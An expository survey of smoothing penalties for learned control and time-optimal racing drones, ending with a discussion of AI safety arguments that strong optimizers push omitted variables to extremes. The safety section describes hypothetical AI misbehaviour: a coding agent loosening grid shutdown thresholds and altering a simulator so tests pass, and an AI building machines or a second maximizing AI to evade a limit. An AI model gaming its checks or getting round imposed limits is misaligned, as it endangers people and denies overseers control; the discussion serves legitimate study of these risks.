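Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the new version, L2C2-v2, on three tasks with two learning algorithms. It made actions smoother in all six cases and improved the return in five. Correcting only one fault helped little, and leaving any one uncorrected made the results markedly worse. On a real four-legged robot, L2C2-v2 reduced joint speeds and torques while following commands about as accurately as before. The robot also stayed upright during sudden sideways commands that made the ordinary policy fall.

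In the same tests, LCP didn't consistently smooth the actions, and it increased jitter on a double pendulum with one of the algorithms. LCP limits the policy's slope only at the observed state, and sensor noise can move the observation outside the region where that slope applies.

These results change how to read the earlier ASAP and CATS comparisons, which both used the original L2C2. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's suggestion that L2C2's good results in earlier studies came from smoothing the critic is less convincing, because the results hardly changed when Kobayashi removed the critic smoothing in 2022.

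### Imitating actions smoothed after the fact

An ordinary filter delays the action because it can use only past actions. ZAPS-DA, which Shamass introduced in May 2026, avoids the delay by filtering recorded actions during training, when later actions are also available. SAC trains the main policy as usual. A second network learns to produce the filtered actions from the current state alone, and only this network drives the car.

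The filter fits a parabola to a window of actions centred on the current one and takes the parabola's value at the centre. With a five-step window, the result is

(−3a_{t−2} + 12a_{t−1} + 17a_t + 12a_{t+1} − 3a_{t+2})/35.

The smoothing leaves a steady change unaltered but shrinks a zigzag between 0.2 and −0.2 to one between about 0.07 and −0.07. Shamass used 17 steps for steering and 7 for throttle and brake, at 10 steps per second.

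In the MetaDrive driving simulator, Shamass compared ZAPS-DA with two versions of CAPS. SAC adjusted the weight of its bonus for randomness automatically in one version and kept it fixed in the other. The table shows averages over three training runs, each with 150 test trips.

| Method | Reward | Arrivals | Crashes | Reduction in steering jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 252 | 83% | 9% | none |
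| CAPS, automatic bonus | 292 | 93% | 7% | 2.0-fold |
| CAPS, fixed bonus | 282 | 86% | 12% | 3.2-fold |
| ZAPS-DA | 251 | 80% | 14% | 14.7-fold |

ZAPS-DA was by far the smoothest, but both CAPS versions earned more reward. ZAPS-DA's reward here was almost the same as ordinary SAC's. The 6.3% loss mentioned earlier comes from a separate set of 150 trips, in which ZAPS-DA reduced steering jitter by a factor of 18.4.

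Crashes may have increased because the filter makes emergency braking start more gently. When the throttle signal jumps from 1 to −1, the five-step filter changes the values on either side of the jump to 0.49 and −0.49. Widening the throttle window from 7 to 17 steps raised the crash rate to 39% and lowered arrivals to 55%, compared with 13% and 84% for the unfiltered policy.

### Costs and conflicting results

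The same method can perform differently in different studies. On the hopper with PPO, L2C2 reduced the smoothness score from 1.71 to 1.34 in Kwak and Hwang's tests but increased it from 1.16 to 1.50 in Ahn and colleagues' tests. The second study used the same L2C2 settings as the first, but its PPO agents were already smoother without L2C2. How the methods rank therefore depends on the underlying learning algorithm and how well it has been tuned.

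Tuning can be a large part of the work. Shamass found that with SAC's automatic bonus, the published CAPS weight made training diverge. The penalty reduced the policy's randomness, SAC increased the bonus to compensate, and the bonus grew without limit. The usable weight was about a hundredth of the published one. ZAPS-DA avoids this conflict because its smoothing doesn't affect the main policy. For the same reason, an engineer can add it to a policy that is already trained.

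Ahn and colleagues found that CATS added 20% to PPO's training time on the walker, and the other methods they compared added between 29% and 84%. CATS has only one setting of its own, while most of the others have three or four. LCP wasn't part of this comparison, but it also takes extra time to train because it needs second derivatives of the policy network. Apart from the original LipsNet, the methods that add only a training penalty need no extra computation once the policy is running.

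Adding a penalty for action changes to the reward requires no change to the learning algorithm. However, according to Ahn and colleagues, earlier studies found that this can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

### Smooth actions at full force

All these methods limit how much the action changes, but none directly limits its size. A motor that runs constantly at full force has no action changes, no zigzags and no sensitivity to the state. Its actions are also perfectly predictable, and a filter leaves them unchanged.

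Saturation can make a policy appear less sensitive. If the policy ends in tanh and its output before tanh has a slope of 20, the action's slope is 20 when the action is 0 but only 0.4 when the action is 0.99. A penalty on differences between the final actions can therefore fall because the policy has moved towards a limit. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that L2C2-v2 made actions smoother but larger on average in several cases, although larger actions are not necessarily saturated.

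Smoothing a control signal may do little to reduce the use of full force. The minimum-time cart, for example, could change its thrust steadily from 1 to −1 over a quarter of a second instead of reversing it instantly. The one-unit trip would then take 2.005 seconds rather than 2, and the motor would still run at full force for 88% of that time.

Reducing force or heat therefore requires penalizing the action's size or lowering its maximum. For the six-step signals in the first table, a penalty of a² totals 6 for both constant full force and the single reversal, but only 0.24 for the small zigzag. This penalty would discourage the full-force signals but barely affect the jitter, so a designer who wants to prevent both also needs a smoothness penalty.

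## Racing drones at the limit of their motors

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible, and the fastest flight uses nearly all the thrust its motors can produce. Lowering the motors' maximum thrust or penalizing large actions therefore slows the drone. Its designers have to decide how much thrust to hold in reserve for corrections and how to keep the motors from overheating.

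### Why the fastest flight drives rotors to their limits

A quadrotor's four rotors all push in the same direction, toward the top of its body. To accelerate sideways, it first has to tilt by running the rotors on one side faster than those on the other. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza, 2021) compares a quadrotor with a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed maximum. To move between two resting positions in the least time, the point accelerates fully for the first half of the trip and brakes fully for the second, like the minimum-time cart. A quadrotor has to rotate to push in a new direction, so it must divide its rotors' force between pushing and turning. In the fastest flights, the rotors drop below full thrust only to rotate the drone.

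A drone hovering at a height of 5 metres takes 1.21 seconds to reach a hover at ground height if it falls upright and then brakes. Unexpectedly, it takes only 0.81 seconds if it flips over, thrusts itself downwards, flips back and brakes.

A plan that uses full thrust leaves no spare thrust for corrections. The drone that Foehn and colleagues built weighs 0.8 kilograms, and each of its four rotors can push with up to 8 newtons, so its total thrust is about four times its weight. Suppose a gust hits while all four rotors are at 8 newtons, and the drone needs a 3-newton difference between the rotors on its two sides to hold its angle. None can push harder, so two have to drop to 5 newtons. The total falls from 32 newtons to 26, and the drone falls behind a plan that required 32. If the plan had required only 3.3 times the drone's weight, each rotor would have been at about 6.5 newtons. Two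 could then have risen to 8 while two dropped to 5, keeping the total at the planned 26.

Foehn and colleagues therefore gave their planner a lower thrust limit than the drone's real one. On a track with seven gates, the planned lap took 7.14 seconds with thrust limited to 2.5 times the drone's weight, 6.27 seconds at 3.15 times, 6.10 seconds at 3.3 and 5.81 seconds at 3.6. If this trend continued, a lap at the drone's full thrust of 4 times its weight would take about 5.5 seconds. Planning at 3.3 therefore adds about 0.6 seconds per lap but leaves the drone spare thrust for corrections.

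The autonomous drone flew the plans for thrust-to-weight ratios of 3.15 and 3.3, and no lap took longer than 6.35 seconds. Two professional racing pilots flew a drone with the same thrust-to-weight limit, and their best laps took 6.39 and 6.45 seconds. The pilots often used less than the available acceleration, which slowed them more than the planner's thrust reserve slowed the autonomous drone. But the autonomous drone had advantages it would not have in most races. A desktop computer spent about 40 minutes planning the path before the flight, and 36 cameras around the hall tracked the drone's position. Even so, it strayed from the planned path by about 0.7 metres.

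### A rotation command between its limits

Whether the best action is bang-bang depends on what the designer treats as the action. Instead of four rotor thrusts, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Optimal Planning for Long-Range Quadrotor Flights*, use the total thrust u_T and the rotation rate u_R, each with its own limits. Their model drone moves in a vertical plane. In scaled units, with θ for the tilt from upright, the dynamics are

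d²x/dt² = u_T sin θ, d²z/dt² = u_T cos θ − 1, dθ/dt = u_R.

Let p_x and p_z be the costates of the horizontal and vertical velocity. As with the cart, each is linear in time. The switching function for the thrust is p_x sin θ + p_z cos θ. It can change sign but never stays at zero, so the thrust is always at a limit.

The switching function for the rotation rate is the costate of the tilt, φ_R, which changes at the rate

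dφ_R/dt = u_T(p_z sin θ − p_x cos θ).

On a singular arc φ_R stays at zero, so the expression in brackets must be zero too, which requires tan θ = p_x/p_z. The drone's thrust then points in the direction in which extra velocity saves the most time. Rotating faster or slower would turn the thrust away from that direction, so the best rotation rate is the rate at which the direction turns, which lies between the limits.

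For example, a drone that flies sideways from one hover to another first tilts forwards at the maximum rate. It then rotates smoothly backwards as it goes from accelerating to braking, and finally tilts forwards at the maximum rate until it is level. Qin and colleagues credit the general pattern to earlier work by Hehn and colleagues, and prove that the thrust switches at most five times and the rotation rate at most four for a broad class of manoeuvres that includes a full flip.

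The planar model assumes that a drone can change its rotation rate instantly. When Foehn and colleagues limited the thrust of each rotor instead, trips between two hovers took 2.0% to 2.7% longer than in two earlier calculations that assumed instant changes. During a fast flight, a network that outputs rotation rates should therefore produce moderate values part of the time, while one that outputs motor commands would be at a limit most of the time.

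### Training networks on a mix of time and energy

A drone can't spend 40 minutes replanning when it strays from its path. A neural network can respond within milliseconds, so Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, trained networks to imitate optimal flights. For each network, they computed 10,000 flights numerically and trained the network to reproduce the rotor commands from the drone's state. This is imitation learning, so the networks didn't have to discover the flights by trial and error. The flights minimized

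(1 − ε)T + ε∫(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)dt,

where T is the flight time and each u runs from 0, a rotor's lowest speed, to 1, its highest. With ε = 1 only energy counts, and with ε = 0 only time does. In one example, moving from ε = 1 to ε = 0 shortened the manoeuvre from 1.65 to 1.2 seconds and changed the rotor command from a smooth curve to a bang-bang signal.

The faster flights were harder to imitate:

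| ε | Energy weight relative to time, ε/(1 − ε) | Network's control error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | time has no weight | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.43% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.29% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.35% |
| 0 | 0 | 8.37% |

The error rises slowly at first and then sharply. This fits the effect of a quadratic cost, which replaces each jump in the command with a ramp. The ramp's width is proportional to the cost's relative weight, so it is a ninth as wide at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0 the ramp becomes a jump, which a network with a continuous output can only approximate.

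The control error is the square root of the mean squared difference from the optimal command, so short mistakes count heavily. A rotor that is at the wrong limit for 0.7% of a 1.2-second flight, or about 8 milliseconds, has an error of 8.4%.

Origer and colleagues then simulated the networks without disturbances, using the same equations that had produced the optimal flights. Even so, stable flight was hard at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0. More training data, longer training or a larger network would reduce the control error, although a larger network runs more slowly on the drone. But a time-optimal flight leaves less control authority, so an error of the same size is harder to correct. Lowering ε both increased the errors and left less room to correct them, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. For fast laps with a real drone, Origer and colleagues set ε to 0.5, and noted that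 a lower value would be faster but less accurate and less stable.

#### When the top rotor speed is wrong

A time-optimal plan depends on knowing how fast the rotors can spin. The test drone was a Parrot Bebop 1, a small selfie drone. Its rotors could reach about 11,300 revolutions per minute (rpm), not the 12,000 originally assumed. This limit fell by about 1 rpm every second as the battery drained.

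Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so a top speed of 11,300 instead of 12,000 means 11% less thrust. Braking force falls by more, because only the thrust in excess of the drone's weight slows a descent. If the planned thrust is 1.7 times the weight but the drone gets only 1.5 times, its braking force is more than a quarter too small.

In the fastest landing from 5 metres, the rotors run at their lowest speed until a critical moment, then at their highest until touchdown. If their top speed is assumed to be 12,000 rpm instead of 10,000, they reach it 0.1 seconds later. A drone descending at 10 metres per second covers a metre in that time, so if its rotors can't reach the assumed speed, it hits the ground before it has stopped. Measuring the rotor speed doesn't prevent the crash, because the shortfall appears only after braking has begun, when it is too late to stop in time.

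Origer and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the measured rotor speeds with the expected ones in flight and lowers the assumed limit when the rotors spin slower than expected. They also trained networks that take this limit as an input. On the real drone, the program found the correct limit about 0.1 seconds after the first rotor saturated. The program can correct only an estimate that is too high. If the estimate is too low, the rotors never reach their real limit, so the program can't measure it.

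An error in the assumed motor limit mattered less than expected. With ε = 0.5, the real drone could still fly around its track when the network assumed a maximum motor speed 1,000 rpm too high, although it strayed further from the optimal path at the start. The energy term had probably left enough control authority to absorb the error. The same error would be more dangerous in a fully time-optimal flight.

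### Direct motor commands and an inner control loop

Another way to keep some motor power in reserve is to have a conventional controller set the motor speeds. Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, trained two networks with PPO and flew both on a Bebop. One network set the four motor speeds directly. The other set targets for total thrust and rotation rates, and an inner control loop used sensor measurements to adjust the motors to meet them. The inner loop needs spare motor power to make corrections, so the researchers limited the second network's commands, based on the fastest stable flights they had achieved.

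Both networks had to fly six laps, starting from a hover, through four gates in a 4-by-3-metre rectangle. They received the same reward for approaching each gate, passing near its centre and not crashing. The table gives the times in seconds, with averages over five real flights for each network.

| | Direct motor commands | Inner control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first lap | 2.97 | 3.20 |
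| Simulation, other five laps | 12.78 | 13.94 |
| **Simulation, total** | 15.75 | 17.14 |
| Real flight, first lap | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Real flight, other five laps | 14.13 | 14.12 |
| **Real flight, total** | 17.35 | 17.40 |

The direct network's lead shrank from 1.39 seconds in simulation to an average of 0.05 seconds in real flight. Repeated flights varied by more than that, taking 17.09 to 17.52 seconds with direct commands and 17.26 to 17.58 seconds with the inner loop. The remaining average lead came entirely from the first lap, where the drone has to accelerate hard from a standstill.

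Most of the advantage disappeared because the direct network depended more on an accurate simulator. It was 1.60 seconds slower in real flight than in simulation, while the network with the inner loop was only 0.26 seconds slower. Ferede and colleagues had given the direct network measurements of errors in thrust and turning force so that it could adjust to them, but had not given it measurements of errors in the motors' response. During the fastest real flight, the motor speeds differed from those in the motor model, and the researchers suggest that this difference may explain the lost time. Retraining the network with a better motor model would test this explanation.

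In simulation, the inner loop's reserve only slowed the drone, because the simulated drone behaved as expected. The real drone didn't behave as expected, and with the reserve it flew almost as fast as it did with the direct network.

### SkyDreamer's penalty on the average command

Researchers at the same university in Delft later built two racing systems, SkyDreamer and MonoRace, on a faster drone. Both systems directly set each motor's command to a value between 0 and 1. In both projects, training in simulation produced policies that switched almost entirely between these two limits and overheated real motors.

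In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that turns camera images into motor commands 90 times a second. A program first reduces each image to a mask that shows which pixels belong to a gate. The agent uses DreamerV3, which trains the policy inside a learned model. It was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for passing near the gate's centre, and penalised for rotating fast but not for using the motors. The resulting policies turned the motors fully on or off, which Verraest and colleagues say can be optimal in simulation but can burn real motors.

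They added a penalty to the policy's loss, adapted from the temporal term of CAPS:

L_smooth = λE‖μ_t − μ_{t−1}‖², with λ = 0.002.

Here μ_t is the average of the policy's random motor commands at step t. The penalty applies to the 16-step (0.18-second) flights that the learned model predicts.

Verraest and colleagues applied the penalty to the average command because DreamerV3, like SAC, gives a bonus for random actions. If the penalty applied to the sampled commands, its expected value would be ‖μ_t − μ_{t−1}‖² plus the variances of both commands, so it would discourage the randomness that the bonus encourages. A similar conflict made training diverge when Shamass combined CAPS with SAC's automatic bonus. In flight, the drone executes the average command, so the randomness used in training adds no jitter.

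The policy then flew 75 laps on three small tracks without a crash, at up to 13 metres per second and with accelerations of up to six times that of gravity. On a larger track it reached 21 metres per second and completed five of six flights. The drone that crashed had its camera mounted at an angle outside the range used in training. These flights show that a policy trained with the penalty can still fly fast, but they don't measure how much the penalty reduced heat or increased lap times.

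### MonoRace's penalty on large changes

In *MonoRace* (January 2026), Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues describe the system they entered in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It estimates the drone's position from one camera and motion sensors, and a small network then sets the motor commands 500 times a second. An early policy switched almost exclusively between the lowest and highest commands, and the motors overheated.

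Bahnam and colleagues put their penalty in the reward. At step k, it subtracts

λ × Σ max(|u_i[k] − u_i[k−1]| − d, 0),

where the sum covers the four motors and d is the largest change that incurs no penalty. They named each network after its fastest real time in seconds, rounded down. The fastest, M16, used λ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, and the second fastest, M17, used λ = 0.005 and d = 0.3.

They also tried a penalty on low commands, proportional to Σ max(0.5 − u_i, 0). M19, one of the networks at the competition, used it, but the penalty on changes worked better and became their main method. The table shows the penalties for one motor over six steps, without the weights because the two systems' objectives have different scales.

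| Motor command | SkyDreamer, squared changes | MonoRace, changes above 0.5 | MonoRace, commands below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on low commands is the same for constant switching and for a single switch, so it gives the policy little reason to switch less often. A policy can avoid this penalty only by keeping every motor at half command or more. In MonoRace's motor model, half command on every motor produces a thrust of about 2.6 times the drone's weight, far too much for a hover. The other penalty has a threshold, d. With d = 0.5, a motor can alternate between 0.25 and 0.75 at every step without incurring it.

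An action-change penalty in the reward normally requires the network to receive its previous commands. MonoRace's network doesn't receive them, but its inputs include the measured rotor speeds, which follow the commands with a short delay and so contain part of the same information.

#### Results in competition

The race was two laps through 11 gates in a hall without a motion-tracking system. MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones and reached a top speed of 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour. It also won a knockout tournament that included human champions. M17 finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and M16 finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while their human opponents didn't record a finishing time. Neither side has a finishing time in the official results for the final, so that win doesn't show that MonoRace was faster. But the human pilots who finished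 their heats took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds, so MonoRace was clearly faster than they were.

Only the two fastest networks used the penalty on changes, so it did not prevent winning times. Three slower networks had neither motor penalty. The networks also differed in their other rewards and in the range of drones they trained on, so their times don't show how the penalty itself affected speed.

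### What the simulators left out

Neither team's first reward put a price on heat, and neither simulator modelled it. In both, the speed ω of a rotor follows

dω/dt = (ω_c − ω)/τ,

where ω_c is the speed that the command would eventually produce and τ is about 0.03 seconds. The simulated motor has no temperature. With MonoRace's τ of 0.025 seconds, a command that alternates between 0 and 1 every 0.01 seconds moves the rotor speed over only about a fifth of its range. The simulated drone therefore flies almost as if its motors were running steadily, while a real motor would draw extra current at every reversal. Training could use this freedom wherever full-force switching saved any time, and had no reason to remove the switching where it saved none.

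Model error needs a different remedy, because a smooth policy can still require more thrust than the drone has. Both teams randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, including its top motor speed, between episodes. A policy that needs all the thrust will crash when the simulated motors are weaker than usual. A policy that keeps some control authority in reserve therefore earns a higher expected return, even though the reward has no term for it.

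SkyDreamer's policy also learned to estimate the top motor speed in flight. In one test, a draining battery cut this speed by about 30%, far outside the range used in training, and reduced the available thrust by roughly half. The policy's estimate followed the change, and the drone adjusted its path and completed all five laps. Origer and colleagues had needed a separate program to track the same limit.

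Random variation protects only against errors that the simulator includes. When Bahnam and colleagues varied all the properties by up to 30% in simulation, every MonoRace network succeeded in about 90% of flights. In real flights, M23 was the most reliable, completing 88% of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. M17 completed only five of seven. It crashed twice because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the drone lost track of its position. The training simulator had no such limit. After Bahnam and colleagues replaced the faulty readings with accelerations predicted from their model of the drone, M17 completed all three further flights.

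## The argument that strong optimizers choose extreme solutions

The racing drones overheated their motors because the reward didn't penalize heat and the simulator didn't model its effects. Some AI safety researchers expect far more capable systems to similarly neglect whatever their objectives leave out, with much worse results. Their argument resembles the bang-bang theorem because in both, an optimizer pushes something to its limit.

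### Edge instantiation and omitted variables

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that, for most objectives people might write down or teach to an advanced AI, the highest-scoring outcome is an extreme that they would find bizarre. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this hypothesis with Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AIs the goal of making people smile. The AI would learn what a smile is from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making as many faces as possible would require making each one as small as possible, so maximizing one quantity pushes another to its limit.

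The tendency towards the smallest faces comes from choosing the highest-scoring option, and a vague goal alone would not produce it. An AI that chose at random from everything resembling a smile might surprise its designers, but it would not systematically favour the smallest faces.

The argument assumes that intelligence doesn't by itself make an AI care what its designers meant, and that human values are too complex to specify simply. If the objective included everything people value, its highest-scoring outcome would be the best one, even if it looked extreme.

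The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Russell uses optimal control theory to support these claims. The connection with bang-bang control is an analogy, and its strength depends on how many of the theorem's conditions also hold for the optimizers they describe.

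The word "often" in Russell's claim matters because a variable that does not affect the objective can take any value. For example, when two carts had to be at rest on their marks as soon as possible, the cart with the shorter trip could move gently or at full force without changing the total time. An optimizer has a reason to push an omitted variable to an extreme only if this raises its score, such as by freeing a limited resource.

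In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model with a limited resource. A person values several attributes of the world, the AI's objective includes only some of them, and increasing any attribute uses more of the resource. They prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score better.

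Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best choice is 5 for each, with a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, with equal weight, and no attribute can fall below zero, these two rise to 7.07 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. The omitted attributes end at an extreme, but the included ones settle at equal values because the constraint is curved.

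Whether this makes the designer worse off depends on the starting point. If diversity and well-being begin at 6 and the other two attributes at 2, the total falls from 16 to 14.1. If all four begin at 2, it rises from 8 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". They also prove that, under a further condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

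The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the attribute may not be able to fall that far. Neth proposes instead that optimization eventually makes things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state that minimizes it is worse than the present one. For instance, a university department that maximizes its number of publications may end up with papers of no significance. If no number of such papers would be as good as its current research, the department would end up worse off.

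### An objective with a missing cost

Suppose an action u between 0 and 1 has a true value of 4u − 8u², but the designer overlooks the 8u² term and sets the optimizer to maximize 4u. The optimizer picks u = 1, which has a true value of −4. The best action is u = 0.25, which has a true value of 0.5.

The designer notices the damage and adds a penalty. The table shows what the optimizer then does.

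| Added penalty | New objective | Chosen action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4u | 1 | −4 |
| 3u | u | 1 | −4 |
| 5u | −u | 0 | 0 |
| 2u² | 4u − 2u² | 1 | −4 |
| 4u² | 4u − 4u² | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8u² | 4u − 8u² | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 16u² | 4u − 16u² | 0.125 | 0.375 |

A linear penalty leaves the objective linear, so it either changes nothing or stops the action completely, except at exactly 4u, where every action scores the same. No weight makes 0.25 the single best action. A quadratic penalty can, and its weight doesn't have to be exact, since any weight between 5 and 20 achieves at least 64% of the best possible value. But the weight can't be too far off, and a weight of 2 is too small to help at all.

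To choose the right form of penalty, the designer has to know how the missing cost grows with u. Suppose the designer has seen the system act only at u = 0.1, where the missing cost is 0.08, and adds a penalty of 0.8u, which matches it exactly there. The optimizer still moves to u = 1, where the penalty is 0.8 and the true cost is 8. Testing the system with small actions would not have revealed the mistake.

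An objective that includes everything of value can still fail if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The AI can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that some objective that values both attributes leads the AI to the worst of the points at which neither can rise without the other falling.

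The value lost when an AI trades off two goods at the wrong rate depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the true value is 2a + b, but the AI maximizes a + 2b. If a and b are nonnegative and can add up to at most 1, the AI puts everything into b and achieves half the best possible value. If instead their squares can add up to at most 1, it chooses about a = 0.45 and b = 0.89 and achieves 80% of the best possible value. In the first case, the AI's choice depends only on which weight is larger, much as a bang-bang control depends only on the sign of the switching function.

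### Which conditions a general AI system would meet

The bang-bang theorem applies when the action is bounded, the dynamics and the objective are linear in the action, and the objective does not penalize the action. The theorem describes an exact optimum, so it predicts a system's behavior only if the system comes close to that optimum.

A motor's voltage has a maximum and a minimum, but many actions of a general AI system have no such scale. For example, no sentence a language model can write is the largest possible one. "Extreme" then has to refer to an effect of the actions, such as how much money an AI spends or how many copies of itself it runs. These quantities also have limits, but the limits can change as the system gains new abilities. According to Arbital, an AI that learned to value smiles might make people happy while it has only ordinary options, then switch to building molecular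 smiley faces once it can.

Few real objectives are linear over such a wide range. But the best value of a single quantity is still at its limit if the objective keeps rising up to that point. For example, 4√u is curved, but its highest value is still at u = 1. Curvature matters more when several quantities share a limited resource, as revenue and engagement quality did in the recommendation example.

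The analogy is closest in the lack of a penalty. Designers can penalize computing time, spending and the harms they think of, but the objective has no penalty for a side effect that nobody has listed.

Near-exact optimization is the most doubtful condition. In the example with the missing cost, as an optimizer gradually increases the action from u = 0, the true value rises until u = 0.25 and becomes negative only after u = 0.5. A weaker optimizer could therefore achieve a better result than a stronger one.

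### Stopping short of the maximum

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this relationship between capability and harm precise for AIs with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and scores higher for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not get these changes accepted.

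Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a very large amount of information about which outcomes are good. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

Less demanding numbers give a much smaller requirement. In their simplest model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the AI must produce a safe outcome at least half the time. The formula then gives a requirement of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with the data developers use to train AI systems. The main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome tells the AI nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues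 relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would probably still be very large.

They also prove that, given even a little information about what people want, optimizing some objective to a suitably limited degree does better than not optimizing at all. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign and that designers can typically fix such flaws.

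Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose from the top fraction of a set of actions instead of taking the best one. The results depend heavily on the set. In the missing-cost example, choosing at random from the top tenth of all actions between 0 and 1 gives an average true value of −3.4. If the set contains only actions between 0 and 0.3, perhaps because people have used them safely before, the average is 0.49.

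Neth discusses a simpler policy of stopping optimization as soon as things get worse. This requires someone to notice the decline in time and an AI that lets people switch it off.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Another way to discourage extremes is to give the AI a goal it can fully achieve by ordinary means. Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to show why this may fail. An AI has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If its objective rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. If its designers forbid it from moving more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. Prohibiting one extreme leads to another because the AI still picks the highest-scoring option left.

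Suppose the designers instead set the score to 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. This is a *satisficing* goal, one that defines what is good enough. The AI may calculate that adding four buckets gives it a 99.9% chance of meeting the goal, because something might remove the water later. Building more machines to keep refilling the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99%. An AI that maximizes its expected score therefore still prefers the extreme plan, even though extra water doesn't increase the score.

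The same problem affects a goal with a curved penalty. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should keep widget production v at 15 and receives a score of −(v − 15)². Its expected score, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* works out, is

−(average of v − 15)² − variance of v.

Suppose ordinary methods produce 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, for an expected score of −4. The AI can improve this score only by making production more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would raise the expected score to −0.01.

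A satisficing goal limits the value of the result but not the effort an AI puts into securing it. Fuller's problem in control theory is a close parallel. It penalizes the square of a cart's distance from its target but not the force used to move the cart, so the motor still runs at full force until the cart arrives.

However, the incentive can be very weak. In the cauldron example, the extreme plan raises the expected score by only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 for building the extra machines would prevent it. The designers would still have to apply that penalty to every similarly extreme plan, and their attempt with the weight limit failed because they had penalized the wrong thing.

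An AI could also accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, without looking for a better one. It would then have no reason to prefer or avoid flooding the workshop. Arbital points out that some part of the AI's planning could determine which plan it chooses, for example a subroutine that favours plans that take up less disk space. The AI might also build a second AI that does maximize the score, since that plan would meet the threshold too. This shows that such an AI could choose an extreme plan, but not that it usually would.

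Arbital lists three possible ways to avoid this problem: an objective that covers everything people care about, limits on optimization at every stage of planning, or an AI that avoids large effects of any kind. It describes all three as difficult.

### Limits, harmless extremes and imperfect optimizers

Engineers choose many of the limits in control problems, and setting a limit can require less knowledge than setting a penalty. In the missing-cost example, maximizing the faulty objective 4u with a cap of u = 0.25 gives the best action. Any cap below 0.5 gives a positive result, even if the designer doesn't know the shape of the cost. The racing quadrotor's planner applied this principle by assuming less thrust than the motors could deliver. But a motor can't get around its voltage limit by building another motor, while the AI with the cauldron got around its weight limit that way. Caps are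 therefore more reliable for a machine with a few known actuators than for a system with many ways to achieve the same effect.

An extreme action can also be harmless. A cart that brakes at full force to stop on its mark does what its designer wants. In control theory, an action is extreme when it is at the limit of the actuator's range, whereas Yudkowsky means outcomes that people would find bizarre, and either can occur without the other. Even when an optimal plan fishes a stock to extinction, the fleet's maximum catch rate is an ordinary working rate.

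A disastrous optimum can also lie away from the extremes. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking a correct objective and adding a narrow spike at the worst possible state, which may be in the middle of the range. The objective is still correct almost everywhere, but a strong enough optimizer ends up at the spike. They acknowledge that such an objective is unnatural and that their proofs show only that harmful objectives exist, not how often training would produce one.

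Finally, trained policies may be far from maximizing their objectives, as with the simulated robots that never found the reward once large actions were penalized, or the agents in the tracking task. The behavior that would maximize an objective may therefore be a poor predictor of what a trained system does.

### Designs that optimize against a grader

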